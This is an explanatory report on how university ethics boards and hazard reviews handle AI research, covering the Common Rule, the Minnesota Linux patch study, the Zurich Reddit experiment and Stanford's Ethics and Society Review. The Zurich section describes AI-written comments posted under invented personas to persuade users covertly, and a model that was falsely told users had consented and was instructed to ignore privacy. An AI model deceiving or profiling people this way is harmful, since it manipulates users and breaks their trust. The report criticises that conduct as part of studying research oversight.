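# Ethics and Hazard Review of AI Research at Universities

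## What university ethics boards review and what they leave out

*The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) reports that more than 80 countries require a committee to approve research on people before it begins. These committees, or ethics boards, are called institutional review boards (IRBs) at American universities and usually research ethics committees elsewhere. The American boards grew out of scandals in medical and social research from the 1960s onward, and their purpose is to protect study participants. Artificial intelligence (AI) research fits that purpose badly because most projects in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data, have no participants. The finished method or model may still hurt people, but they are usually not part of the study, and as a rule no university committee is responsible for considering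 harm to them.

University ethics review covers how a study treats its participants. Hazard review, done before a project starts or before its results are published, covers the harm those results could do to everyone else. The two are easy to confuse. A project can pass ethics review without a hazard review, and machine learning projects usually do.

### Who can get hurt

The people closest to a study are its participants and, in machine learning, the people whose records or posts make up the training data. Someone may identify them, or the model may reveal what it learned about them. Elisa Hurley (2022), then executive director of PRIM&R, an American association for people who run research ethics programs, writes in *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* that experts consider these risks rather low. That judgment may be out of date. Mark Dredze, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins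 University, told PRIM&R's 2023 meeting that researchers used to be more confident that training data would stay private after a model was made public, according to the trade newsletter Report on Research Compliance (2024).

Hurley sees the more serious danger to the people on whom the system is later used. Her example is an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to pick out patients who needed extra care. Its designers used past spending on a patient to measure medical need. Black patients have less access to care, so less is spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated their need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the error in 2019. Nobody had intended harm, and the patients affected had never enrolled in a study. The harm also fell on Black patients as a group, which makes it hard to see in any single case.

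A system that works exactly as its makers intended can still be deliberately misused. In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, at Stanford University, reported that a program could predict from a photograph of a face whether the person was gay or straight. They trained it on pictures that people had posted of themselves online. Hurley recounts that critics feared what a government could do with such a tool in a country where homosexuality is illegal or dangerous. Better data would not remove that danger, because a more accurate program would be more useful to a persecutor. Research like this, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, is called dual-use research.

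### How a project comes under review

The governing text in the United States is the Common Rule, Subpart A of part 46 in title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted it in 1991 and revised it substantially in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)*, 2026). Compliance with the revised version has been required since January 2019. The rule applies to human-subjects research that federal agencies conduct or support, and nearly all American universities hold their other human-subjects research to the same standard.

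A board under the rule has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are outside science and one with no tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or reject it. A study that needs approval cannot lawfully start until the board grants it. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out a short series of definitions that determine which projects need approval.

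The project has to be research, meaning a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." Almost any machine-learning paper meets that definition. Collecting the data often doesn't, because a hospital keeps medical records to treat patients and a social media company stores posts to run its business. Researchers who later download the data are therefore using a collection that no board reviewed.

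The project must also involve a human subject, defined as "a living individual about whom an investigator" either (1) obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person and then uses or analyzes it, or (2) obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates identifiable private information. The rule treats blood and tissue samples the same way. The board has no authority over a project that does neither. Most work on training algorithms, game-playing programs or robot control is outside its authority for this reason.

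The definition of a human subject covers only people "about whom" researchers obtain information. Many AI projects pay people on crowdsourcing platforms to label images or rate a model's answers. These workers interact with the researchers, but a label that marks a picture as a dog is information about the picture. Hawkins and Mittelstadt report that it is often unclear whether such workers meet the definition.

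In projects built on existing data, the people in the data are human subjects only if the information is both identifiable and private. Information is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or could readily find out. It is private if it concerns behavior in a setting where a person can reasonably expect not to be observed or recorded, or if the person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it will not be made public, as with a medical record. People who post on an open website are not human subjects because their posts are not private, and patients in a file of hospital records without names are usually not human subjects because the records are not identifiable.

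Even when data are both identifiable and private, the rule exempts several kinds of secondary research, which is research on material collected for another purpose. One exemption covers identifiable private information that is publicly available. This combination is odd, and the rule's boundary between private and public information is unclear. Another exemption applies if the investigator records the information without identifiers, contacts nobody and makes no attempt to re-identify anyone. Others cover certain uses of health data under federal privacy law and certain data that the government itself collected. A research group that obtains patient files and leaves out identifiers when recording the data can thus use an exemption.

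Few AI projects are left after these steps, and those tend to get a light review. The board's chair or one experienced member can review a study without a meeting if it belongs to a category that HHS lists and poses no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or a routine examination. That reviewer can approve the study or ask for changes but cannot reject it. Donella Comeau, vice chair of the IRB at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, said at the 2023 meeting that boards mostly treat AI research like any other research and may class it as minimal risk or exempt. According to Report on Research Compliance, she added that boards often do not get complete disclosures, partly because of commercial secrecy.

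### The long-range effects clause

Even a review by the full board does not cover the finished system. To approve a study, the board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. When weighing those risks, under the long-range effects clause of the HHS rule, the board should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research," such as effects on public policy.

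The clause excludes harm from using a study's results, but not harm from carrying out the study. A board may ask whether a leak of the training data could embarrass the people in it. It should not weigh the chance that an employer will use the finished model to screen out disabled applicants, or that a police force will use it to track dissidents. However, the board does weigh the value of the new knowledge to society as a benefit. Hurley regards this as a problem, and others have proposed changing the clause.

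The approval criterion covers only risks "to subjects," so a narrower reading of the clause on "long-range" effects would do little to bring wider harms into an IRB's review. The clause could be read more narrowly, since harm that begins the day a model goes online is hardly "long-range," and the example in the text, which concerns public policy, is much vaguer than a biased hospital algorithm. The rule does mention risks to "others" in the duty to report unanticipated problems once a study is under way, but not in the criteria for approval. The clause keeps wider harms out of the IRB's decision but leaves the university free to set up another body to examine them, which few have done.

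### The face-photograph study, step by step

The 2017 study shows how these provisions work together. It predates the current text, but the older version had the same clause and a similar exemption for public data, so the current wording can be used to follow how the rules applied to the study.

The project was research, and the photographs showed living people. Collecting pictures that are already online involves no interaction with the people in them, so the outcome depends on whether the pictures were identifiable private information. They were arguably identifiable, because they showed faces. They were probably not private, because the people had posted them and been open about their orientation where others could see both. Under the rule, information provided for a specific purpose is private only if the person could also reasonably expect it to stay out of public view, so posting pictures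 for friends or possible partners rather than for a classifier does not by itself make them private. The program also generated new information by guessing each person's orientation, but for the people in the training data, the guess revealed nothing they had not already disclosed.

On this reading, the people in the photographs were not human subjects. If a board disagreed, the exemption for publicly available information would probably apply, as would the one for data recorded without identifiers if the researchers had kept no names. If the board still insisted on a review, it would consider the risk to the people in the photographs and find it small. The person at greatest risk is someone in another country whose picture the police run through a copy of the program years later. The board would not consider that risk, because that person is not a subject and the clause excludes the effects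 of applying the knowledge gained.

The rule treats benefits differently from risks. Wang and Kosinski presented their result partly as a warning that faces in public photographs could expose gay people to danger. A board could count that warning as important knowledge while leaving out the danger itself. A hazard review might still have let the study go ahead, perhaps with conditions on releasing the program, since the argument for publishing a warning has some force. But the rule has no step for weighing the value of the warning against the danger.

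### What the government's own advisers concluded

The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) was a standing panel of outside experts that advised HHS. In July 2022 it approved *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which HHS still keeps online. The members could not agree on a definition of AI, but they concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of research participants, because the research relies on exemptions that predate the common use of very large datasets.

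The committee applied the definitions in the same way and found that only some AI studies would need review. These studies would probably count as minimal risk and qualify for a waiver of informed consent. The committee also expected most IRBs to read the long-range effects clause as ruling out protection against group harms, such as profiling or reinforcing existing bias.

The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) most sharply criticized the uneven treatment of risk and benefit. It argued that AI research may harm or benefit everyone, but that for people other than the research subjects, the regulations count only the benefits. Consent forms have the same imbalance, since researchers must disclose foreseeable risks to the subject but expected benefits "to the subject or to others." In the committee's view, this discrepancy favors AI research, because its most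 important harms fall on groups. As a precedent, the committee cited genetic research at Arizona State University on samples from members of the Havasupai Tribe, in which ordinary biomedical work raised concerns about harm to the group.

The committee also questioned whether removing names still protects anyone. Researchers who combine large datasets can infer things that a person never disclosed, and the committee asked whether they could in effect build "virtual subjects" and study them without any of the duties owed to real ones. It urged HHS to reexamine the meaning of identifiability, as the revised rule requires federal agencies to do at least every four years. It also asked for a clearer line between public and private information, and for guidance on considering harm to affected groups when HHS decides which AI projects to fund.

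SACHRP did not want to leave the whole problem to universities. It reasoned that many foreseeable harms extend far beyond one institution, and that separate local solutions would produce a patchwork that favored people who were already better protected. Its suggested tools did include one local experiment, Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which requires researchers to address their project's risks to society before certain grants are released.

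HHS terminated the committee effective March 31, 2025. The department disbanded 77 advisory boards that year, more than a quarter of its total, after closing two in fiscal year 2024, according to a *Nature* analysis in Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. HHS's human-research office held a public workshop on applying the Common Rule to AI in 2024, but no change to the regulation followed.

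The rule has not changed since the committee wrote. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the 2018 requirements as the law in force, and it listed as an open question whether they should apply to secondary research that uses private identifiable information to develop AI. Any change now under consideration would mean less review. In a statement of regulatory priorities, HHS said it was considering a revision to reduce the burden on researchers and boards, partly by expanding exemptions. Avi Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew-language article *Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Human Research*, reported in October that this was still a declared intention and that there was no text of the new exemptions. The planned changes Blizovsky describes include wider exemptions for some low-risk studies and more flexibility over negligible changes to approved studies,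 but none concerns the long-range effects clause.

### How rarely boards see AI work

The most often cited figure for the size of the gap comes from Santy, Rani and Choudhury's *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (2021), a study of papers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language. They searched the field's main archive for phrases such as "ethics committee" and "IRB," then checked 210 matching papers by hand and found that about 94% had obtained approval. Fewer than 0.8% of all papers since 2006 had sought it. The share since 2016 was higher, but still under 1.3%. The count stops in 2020, before chatbots reached a mass public, so it does not give the current rate.

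The 0.8% figure does not measure misconduct because, as Hawkins and Mittelstadt point out, many papers in the field involve no direct contact with participants or crowdworkers and would not be subject to review. A paper on a better translation algorithm, for example, would have nothing for an ethics board to review.

The explanation covers only part of the shortfall. *Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?* (2021), which proposes a checklist for responsible use of language data, points out that far more than 1% of papers come from American institutions and have something to do with data collection. Santy and colleagues made a rough comparison for the field's leading conference in 2020, where 5.4% of accepted papers were in the track for new datasets and evaluations, while 1.7% of all papers had sought approval. To exclude papers that had no reason to seek review, Hawkins and Mittelstadt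 counted only those that had gathered data from crowdworkers. Of 143 such papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, between 2018 and 2021, 15 disclosed a review, none of them from 2018 or 2019. Some of the other 128 may have had a review and not reported it, although Santy and colleagues think that unlikely in their own field, and some may have used workers who fell outside the definition of a human subject.

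The few approvals that language researchers did obtain were mostly for work with the people who supplied or labeled the data. Santy and colleagues sorted 58 of the papers by the part of the work that had gone to a board. Data collection accounted for 24 and data labeling for 20, while one paper had approval for reusing an existing dataset and one for a whole system.

More expertise on the boards would help with some of this. *Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?* warns that some boards cannot judge legal compliance well, and Cornell University's IRB now meets with the university's chief information security officer and a liaison from its lawyers. These additions serve participants' privacy and the university's legal position, but they do not extend the board's remit to people outside the study.

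### The other offices

Some university offices consider more than the risks to research participants, but they mostly get involved for physical or legal reasons. Biosafety committees review work with engineered genetic material and dangerous organisms. The 2024 federal policy on dual-use life-science research covers certain experiments with listed pathogens and toxins, but only encourages oversight of computer models that could help someone design a dangerous agent. In May 2025 a presidential order directed the White House science office to revise or replace that policy. The National Institutes of Health has also drafted a new biosafety policy, and CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy* is a guide to it for biomedical research organizations. Export control offices check whether technology, software or data may lawfully go to foreign countries or foreign nationals, but American rules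 largely exempt fundamental research that a university intends to publish. A typical machine-learning project involves no organisms and leads to a public paper, often with the code attached, so none of these offices has a reason to review it.

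## Two computing studies that university review did not stop

Researchers at the University of Minnesota and the University of Zurich caused an outcry when each group tested an online community without its permission. The Minnesota researchers went to the IRB only after the outcry, and the IRB concluded that the study was not research on human subjects and so did not review it. In Zurich, a faculty committee reviewed the study before it began and recommended changes, but the researchers ignored most of them. Only the Zurich study used AI. The Minnesota study was security research, but the IRB's reason for not reviewing it also keeps most machine-learning projects out of review.

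### Minnesota: flawed patches for the Linux kernel

Linux is a free operating system, and the kernel is its core. Anyone can propose a change to the kernel, called a patch, by emailing it to the programmers who maintain that part of the code. The maintainers read the patch and accept or reject it. Kangjie Lu, an assistant professor of computer science at Minnesota, and the graduate students Qiushi Wu and Aditya Pakki wanted to show that an attacker could abuse this process. They tested the process with "hypocrite commits," their name for patches that look helpful but carry a flaw.

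Between August 9 and August 21, 2020, the team sent the maintainers four patches, using false identities, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. One of the four turned out to be valid. The University of Minnesota's computer science department said in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) that none got past the review stage. The direct harm was therefore to the maintainers, who spent time on patches that their senders believed were bad.

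The team posted its paper online on February 10, 2021, but few people noticed for months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Banned UMN Researchers Apologize to Linux Community*. On April 6, Minnesota researchers sent five more patches. These came from a separate project to detect bugs that other patches had introduced, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. The department later insisted that its researchers had sent them in good faith, but conceded that they were superfluous and of poor quality. The maintainers were already wary of the university, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, banned the entire university from contributing.

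The department's two heads suspended the research on April 21. In *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (Heimdahl and Terveen, 2021), they wrote that they had learned its details that day and promised to investigate both the method and "the process by which this research method was approved." Two days later, the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the kernel's development, sent the university a list of demands. The researchers apologized on April 24 in *An open letter to the Linux community* (Lu, Wu and Pakki, 2021) and promised to meet the community's expectations as well as the IRB's requirements.

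Four emails created far more work for the maintainers than just reading them. The foundation's Technical Advisory Board rechecked the kernel changes it had accepted from the researchers and published a report on May 5. According to HotHardware, Minnesota had submitted nearly 400 bug fixes since 2018.

### When the Minnesota IRB was consulted, and what it decided

The IRB had not cleared the study in advance, although the department's promise to look into how the method "was approved" could suggest that it had. Lu approached the IRB only after the controversy had become public, according to Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021). The IRB then confirmed that it did not review projects of this type, as is generally the case for computer science experiments. The researchers reported that the IRB had found the study not to be human research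 and had given them a formal exemption letter. These are legally different, because an exempt study is human-subjects research in a category that the Common Rule excuses, whereas the rule does not apply at all to a study without human subjects. The IRB would not have weighed the study's risks in a full review in either case.

The reasoning was probably based on the phrase "about whom" in the Common Rule's definition of a human subject. The team wanted to learn whether the kernel's review process catches malicious patches. By this reasoning, the maintainers were part of the process, but the information was not about them.

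The study can be read at least as naturally as research on human subjects, since the researchers wrote to particular people, deceived them and observed whether they noticed. A psychologist who sent faulty manuscripts to journal editors to see which ones spotted the errors would have trouble arguing that the editors were not subjects. Kroah-Hartman thought of himself as having been "researched on," and he told Times Higher Education that he was unhappy to find out afterward.

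Treating the maintainers as subjects would have required IRB review, and the IRB could have demanded consent or a different design. That review would have done less to protect people who use Linux. A flawed patch that got through would have put systems at risk in fields such as healthcare and space travel, whose users were not part of the study under any reading of the rule. The IRB might still have asked how the team planned to keep its patches out of the released kernel, but the approval criterion on risk mentions only subjects.

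Minnesota did not respond by widening the IRB's reach. Michael Oakes, the incoming interim vice-president for research, had led IRBs at Minnesota and elsewhere for 20 years. He thought it was misguided to apply IRB procedures to computer science experiments and wanted oversight to happen within the department. He said the university had counseled Lu on his mistakes. He agreed that the team should have asked permission first, and he urged the department to start a wider discussion of computer science as a field with direct consequences for human rights. Scott Desposato, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who studies IRBs, also thought computer scientists should ask permission whenever possible.

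Oakes's proposal has some appeal, because computer scientists would understand the method better than a general board would. However, the department's heads learned the details of this study eight months after the patches went out. Departmental oversight would have required a procedure that told them sooner. The department's statement of May 9 promised to educate faculty and students in ethical research but announced no such procedure. The University of Minnesota's web page on the incident lists nothing later than that statement.

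Linux's Technical Advisory Board made more specific proposals. According to *The TAB report on the UMN affair* on the Linux news site LWN, the board recommended an internal review process for submitted patches and a guide to best practices, which it would write with researchers. Both would address how researchers deal with the kernel community, and neither depends on a university deciding whether a maintainer is a human subject.

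### Zurich: AI-written comments on a debate forum

Reddit is made up of forums, called subreddits, that volunteer moderators run under their own rules. On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. Users can award a "delta" to a commenter who shifts their view. The forum forbids undisclosed AI-generated comments.

In April 2024 a researcher at the University of Zurich asked the Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences to review a project on using AI to reduce polarization in political debate, Ho (2025) reported in The Washington Post. Only one of the project's four studies would use AI chatbots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging." It advised the researchers to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and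 comply fully with the platform's rules, according to a university statement quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The university says that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the study only afterward. It ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The researchers set up 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, and used a large language model, a program that generates text, to write replies to people's posts. Some replies were written as if by invented people, including, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement.

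To tailor the argument, the researchers also had a separate AI model read the posting history of the person who would receive the reply and guess that person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The researchers falsely told this model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, and instructed it not to worry about ethics or privacy.

Over the four months, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and collected 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The team's draft paper found the AI three to six times more persuasive than human commenters. A delta shows that someone publicly acknowledged a good argument, but it is weaker evidence of a lasting change of mind.

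The study did not follow the committee's advice on at least two points. The researchers knowingly broke the rule against AI comments, and they did not tell users about the study while it was running. The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched to personalized arguments without going back to the committee.

The committee's rules made that easy because researchers decide for themselves whether a change needs a new application. Under its rules of procedure, the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), they should apply if the change would turn a clear "no" on the faculty's self-assessment checklist into any other answer. A study that already involved deception and unknowing participants would have had "yes" answers from the start, so adding personal profiles might have changed none of the answers,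 even though it made the study considerably more intrusive.

### Why the committee could not enforce its advice

The committee's review was advisory, so researchers may lawfully ignore its recommendations. The university told 404 Media that the assessments are "not legally binding" and that researchers are responsible for carrying out and publishing their work. Under rules of procedure in force since February 2021, the committee examines a project when its leader applies, then gives an opinion that is positive, negative or positive with conditions. If the opinion is negative, the committee suggests improvements and the researcher may apply again. The rules give the committee no power to halt a study and set no penalty for going ahead despite a negative opinion.

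Switzerland's federal law on human research requires researchers who study disease or the structure and function of the human body to apply to a separate committee run by the canton. Studies that record only behavior usually fall outside that law, according to the faculty committee's guidance, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025). An experiment on whether an argument changes someone's mind would ordinarily be such a study. The faculty committee's main leverage is therefore that some journals and funders require it to have registered a study, and researchers who don't need those journals or funders can skip registration.

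### The warning, the draft and the investigation

The moderators revealed the experiment to the forum on April 26, 2025. They had already complained to the university and asked it to block publication. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the ethics committee replied that the university had looked into the matter and formally warned the principal investigator. The committee added that it had no authority to block publication, and that doing so would be disproportionate anyway because the project yielded important insights and the risks, such as trauma, were minimal.

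That position soon changed after the experiment drew publicity. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, and Reddit banned the accounts. Within days the university announced that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish. It also promised to investigate the case in detail, including its own assessment procedures, and said the committee would adopt a stricter review process and coordinate with online communities before experiments on them.

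The university distanced itself from the Reddit project, telling Swissinfo that no Zurich researchers or students had been engaged in it while it was running, so responsibility lay with the researchers. This is hard to reconcile with the university's formal warning. It is unclear whether the investigator it had warned was the person who had left in September. Even the canton's data protection commissioner, who was concerned about the profiling of users, told Swissinfo that she did not know whether the university or individuals had conducted the research, and had not opened a formal investigation.

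The university does not appear to have published the outcome of the detailed investigation, but its current documents partly show what changed. The faculty's checklist for spring 2026, the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), includes a question about whether a study might conflict with the norms of a platform or community to which its participants belong. The notes specifically mention online platforms and explain that meeting a community's expectations often requires working with its representatives. Researchers need not follow every local rule, but they must carefully weigh and justify any departure.

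This question is missing from what appears to be an earlier English version of the same checklist, the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences Ethics Committee's *Checklist to Self-Assess Studies Concerning Their Ethical Safety* (2022). It is not certain whether the faculty added the question because of the Reddit study. The older version made an application to the committee "mandatory" if the researcher answered "yes" to any of the relevant questions. The 2026 version only recommends an application, even for a researcher who plans to experiment on people without their knowledge.

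For studies that come before the committee, the 2025 guidance requires researchers who deceive participants or collect data covertly to explain the deception as soon as data collection ends. If they collected data covertly, they also need each person's written consent before using it. A repeat of the study would probably fail this requirement, because hundreds of pseudonymous Reddit users would be hard to reach. But the same committee would judge it, and the 2021 rules of procedure still allow the committee only to state an opinion.

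### The researchers' defense

The researchers did not dispute that they had broken the forum's rules. In a note that the moderators published, the researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, because people respond differently when they know they are arguing with a machine. They had read every comment themselves to make sure none was harmful. They also thought the setting was favorable, since people on r/changemyview ask for arguments against their opinions. Above all, they thought the subject was important enough to society to justify breaking the rules. They later apologized for the discomfort they had caused.

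The claim of low risk is the weakest part of this. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst ethics violations she had seen and rejected the idea that deceiving a community without its consent could be low risk. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst proposed asking whether a study exposes people only to the kind of risk they meet in daily life. She thought an AI posing as a trauma therapist probably failed this test, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. Checking each comment for harmful content would not catch this problem, since the harm could come from who the commenter pretended to be.

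Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, pointed to harm to the community as well as to individual users. The forum works because people believe they are arguing with other people. If they stop believing it, the community loses something even if no member is measurably harmed.

The argument about consent is stronger. Hurst accepted that researchers may sometimes go without consent, provided that no other method can answer the question, the knowledge is worth the intrusion, and participants learn the truth as soon as possible and can withdraw their data. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, psychologists in Ireland who study misinformation, likewise hold that some research in their field would be impossible without deception. But they add that researchers can tell people they are in a study and get their consent while disguising exactly what it is about.

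The moderators said that OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on users who had not consented. That avoids the ethical problem, but people who unknowingly argue with an AI may behave differently from people who rate its arguments in a test. The Zurich team could fairly say that only a covert experiment would show whether they do.

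The need for secrecy toward users does not explain why the researchers also kept the experiment from the moderators, who could have agreed to keep quiet until it was over. Hurst compared the moderators to a school administration, whose permission a researcher would need before studying the pupils, and said she would have required the moderators' authorization. Given how they reacted, they might well have refused, but that is a poor reason for not asking. Keeping the test secret also did not require inventing a rape survivor.

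The remaining argument, that the study had public value, depends on the quality of the science. Dominique Sprumont, president of the research ethics commission in the canton of Vaud, thought it "more than dubious," and bad science cannot justify a breach of trust. The university's committee had taken the opposite view of the study's worth when it declined to oppose publication. Both were weighing the knowledge the experiment had produced against the risk to its participants. Ethics committees exist to make such judgments, but the one in Zurich had no power to enforce its own.

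### A board without jurisdiction and a board without power

The two failures call for different remedies. Federal rules give IRBs binding review, meaning that they can stop a project. If the maintainers had counted as human subjects, the Minnesota team would have needed its IRB's decision before sending anything. But the IRB lacked jurisdiction over the project, so giving it stronger sanctions would have changed nothing.

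A researcher submitted the project to Zurich's committee seven months before the study began, and the committee identified two of the main problems in advance, the lack of information for participants and the conflict with Reddit's rules. Broader definitions of research on people would not have helped, because the committee already had jurisdiction. It could not require researchers to follow its advice before going ahead, and it lost some of its influence when a researcher left the university.

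Reviewers also had limited foresight, which the power to make binding decisions would not have fixed. Hurst admitted that as a committee member she might not have predicted that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. A binding decision in April 2024 would have been based on the plan at that time. Someone would have had to check on the study while it was running to catch the invented identities or the later profiling.

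Neither body was asked what other people might do with the findings. The Minnesota paper described a way to hide flaws in software that many other programs depend on. The Zurich draft indicated that a language model could outperform people at changing minds in a public forum. Both results could help defenders as well as people who wanted to use the methods, and the Zurich team recommended that platforms develop safeguards against AI manipulation. Even if Minnesota's IRB had taken the case, under the long-range effects clause it would still have had to leave possible misuse out of its review.

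In Zurich, none of the committee's three recommendations concerned misuse. The faculty's current advice to applicants, *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (University of Zurich, 2025), tells them to limit an application to documenting how they will treat participants. The notes to the 2026 checklist recognize that research can harm social groups or society as a whole even when it respects each participant's rights, but they raise this in connection with studying communities that have their own norms. The checklist has no question about what other people could do with the finished method.

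The decision not to publish did little to close that gap. The team had already shared its preliminary results, and when public access to the draft ended on April 30, Retraction Watch replaced its link with one to a copy it had downloaded.

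## How Stanford's Ethics and Society Review works

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is a hazard review that researchers must complete before they receive certain grants. A faculty panel reads each proposal, considers how the results could harm people outside the study, and works with the researchers to reduce the danger. The ESR is separate from Stanford's IRB, so the long-range effects clause does not apply to it. It began in 2020 with grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research in many departments.

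### Why the founders tied review to grant money

The idea for the ESR came from a failed grant application. Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean at Stanford, pointed out in an email about the application that IRBs deal with risks to human subjects rather than to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same application, recalls in a Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences *Q&A* that her comment expressed an uncertainty he had felt during his career. He developed the idea with Margaret Levi, a political scientist, and they proposed it to HAI. HAI's leaders introduced them to David Magnus, a bioethicist with long experience of ethics review, and the four became the ESR's chairs.

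Stanford's Ethics and Society Review was meant to reach researchers who would never volunteer for an ethics review. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala et al., 2021) explains why the existing options were inadequate. Checklists and drop-in sessions attract people who already care about ethics. Some conferences require authors to discuss ethics in their papers, but by then the authors have already chosen their data, model and partners. An IRB acts early enough, but most AI research at Stanford proceeds without IRB review.

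Researchers who don't need an IRB's approval still need funding, and they usually apply for it while they can still change the design. The founders therefore saw funding as a rare point at which a university has leverage over every applicant. Timing also persuaded James Landay, the computer scientist and HAI associate director who agreed to the pilot. He said in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) that a review can have the most effect at the start of a project. The founders also borrowed from Microsoft Research, whose ethics program considers effects on communities as well as individuals. They suggested that companies could attach a similar review to other resources, such as permission to hire staff or interns.

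This leverage applies only to projects that seek the funder's money. A Stanford researcher with a federal grant or a corporate sponsor could build the same model without going through the ESR, and an applicant who disliked the panel's requests could look for money elsewhere.

The funder also has to cooperate. HAI added the statement to its application form and left time for the review before paying out money. It let the panel contact applicants who did not yet have an official offer, and it estimated the number of proposals in advance so that the founders could recruit enough panelists. This gave an outside group some influence over HAI's grants, although HAI kept the final decision.

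### The original procedure

Applicants first wrote a two-part ESR statement. In the first part, they described the risks their research posed to the society it was aimed at, to groups within that society that might suffer more than others, and to the rest of the world. In the second, they set out principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and the design decisions they had made to apply those principles. They also had to consider what would happen if a company outside their control copied the work.

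In the founders' example, a healthcare algorithm might be biased against Black people. The principle could be that researchers should audit all such algorithms for their effects on under-represented groups. The design commitment would be a plan to collect the data for that audit.

Applicants often find it easier to state principles than to make specific commitments. In a letter to the National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) and scholars from the ESR described a team that fears doctors will rely too heavily on its decision-support tool. The team promises to augment doctors' judgment rather than replace it. The panel might reply that this is not enough and ask which features would keep doctors thinking for themselves.

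The minimum length of the statement ranged from one page to several, depending on the project and the size of the grant. HAI carried out its usual merit review and sent the panel only the proposals it wanted to fund. This saved the panel work, but applicants HAI rejected got no advice about hazards their projects might create if funded elsewhere.

At least two panelists read each proposal, one from the project's broad field, such as medicine or engineering, and another with a different perspective. The panel drew on nine departments, including computer science, history, anthropology and philosophy. Panelists commented on the possible harms, whether the applicants had found ways to reduce them, and whether those measures were part of the research design. They also scored their concern from 1 (none) to 5 (very concerned). The chairs used the scores, which applicants never saw, to decide which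 projects the panel should discuss and which should go back to the researchers.

The panel then met to discuss the most worrying or difficult proposals. Members disagreed about how aggressively to raise problems, when to recommend rejection, and whether bad study design is an ethical matter. Sociologists often think it is, because wrong conclusions can influence public policy and damage trust in the field. At the end of the meeting, the chairs and panelists decided which projects to recommend immediately and which researchers had to answer the panel's concerns.

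All applicants received the comments on their proposal without the panelists' names. Because the panelists were judging colleagues at their own university, the chairs handled the correspondence after the first comments. If the researchers had to reply, the chairs passed the reply to the panelists, gathered their views and wrote back. If email was not bringing the two sides closer to agreement, the chairs moved the discussion to a meeting. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange took one to two weeks, and the researchers' written replies were added to the original statement. In the first year, researchers on 16 of the 41 projects had to reply at least once, and the panel eventually supported all 41.

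Finally, the panel sent HAI its recommendation. It could advise against funding, but only as a last resort after long discussion. If the panel and the researchers could not agree, HAI's leadership decided. The ESR had more power than the Zurich committee because HAI held the money until the researchers had completed the process. But the panel could not stop a project. Levi said the aim was to make sure that researchers had good reasons for their choices, and that "the decisions are ultimately up to the individual researcher."

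### How it differs from an IRB

| | IRB | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Risks to the people in a study | Risks to society, to groups within it and to the world |
| Trigger | Research on human subjects | An application to a participating grant program |
| Timing | Before researchers collect data, with regular deadlines for applications | Before the funder releases the money, on the grant program's schedule |
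| Outcomes | Approval, return with comments or, rarely, rejection | Recommendation to fund, return with comments, a request for a conversation or, rarely, a recommendation not to fund |
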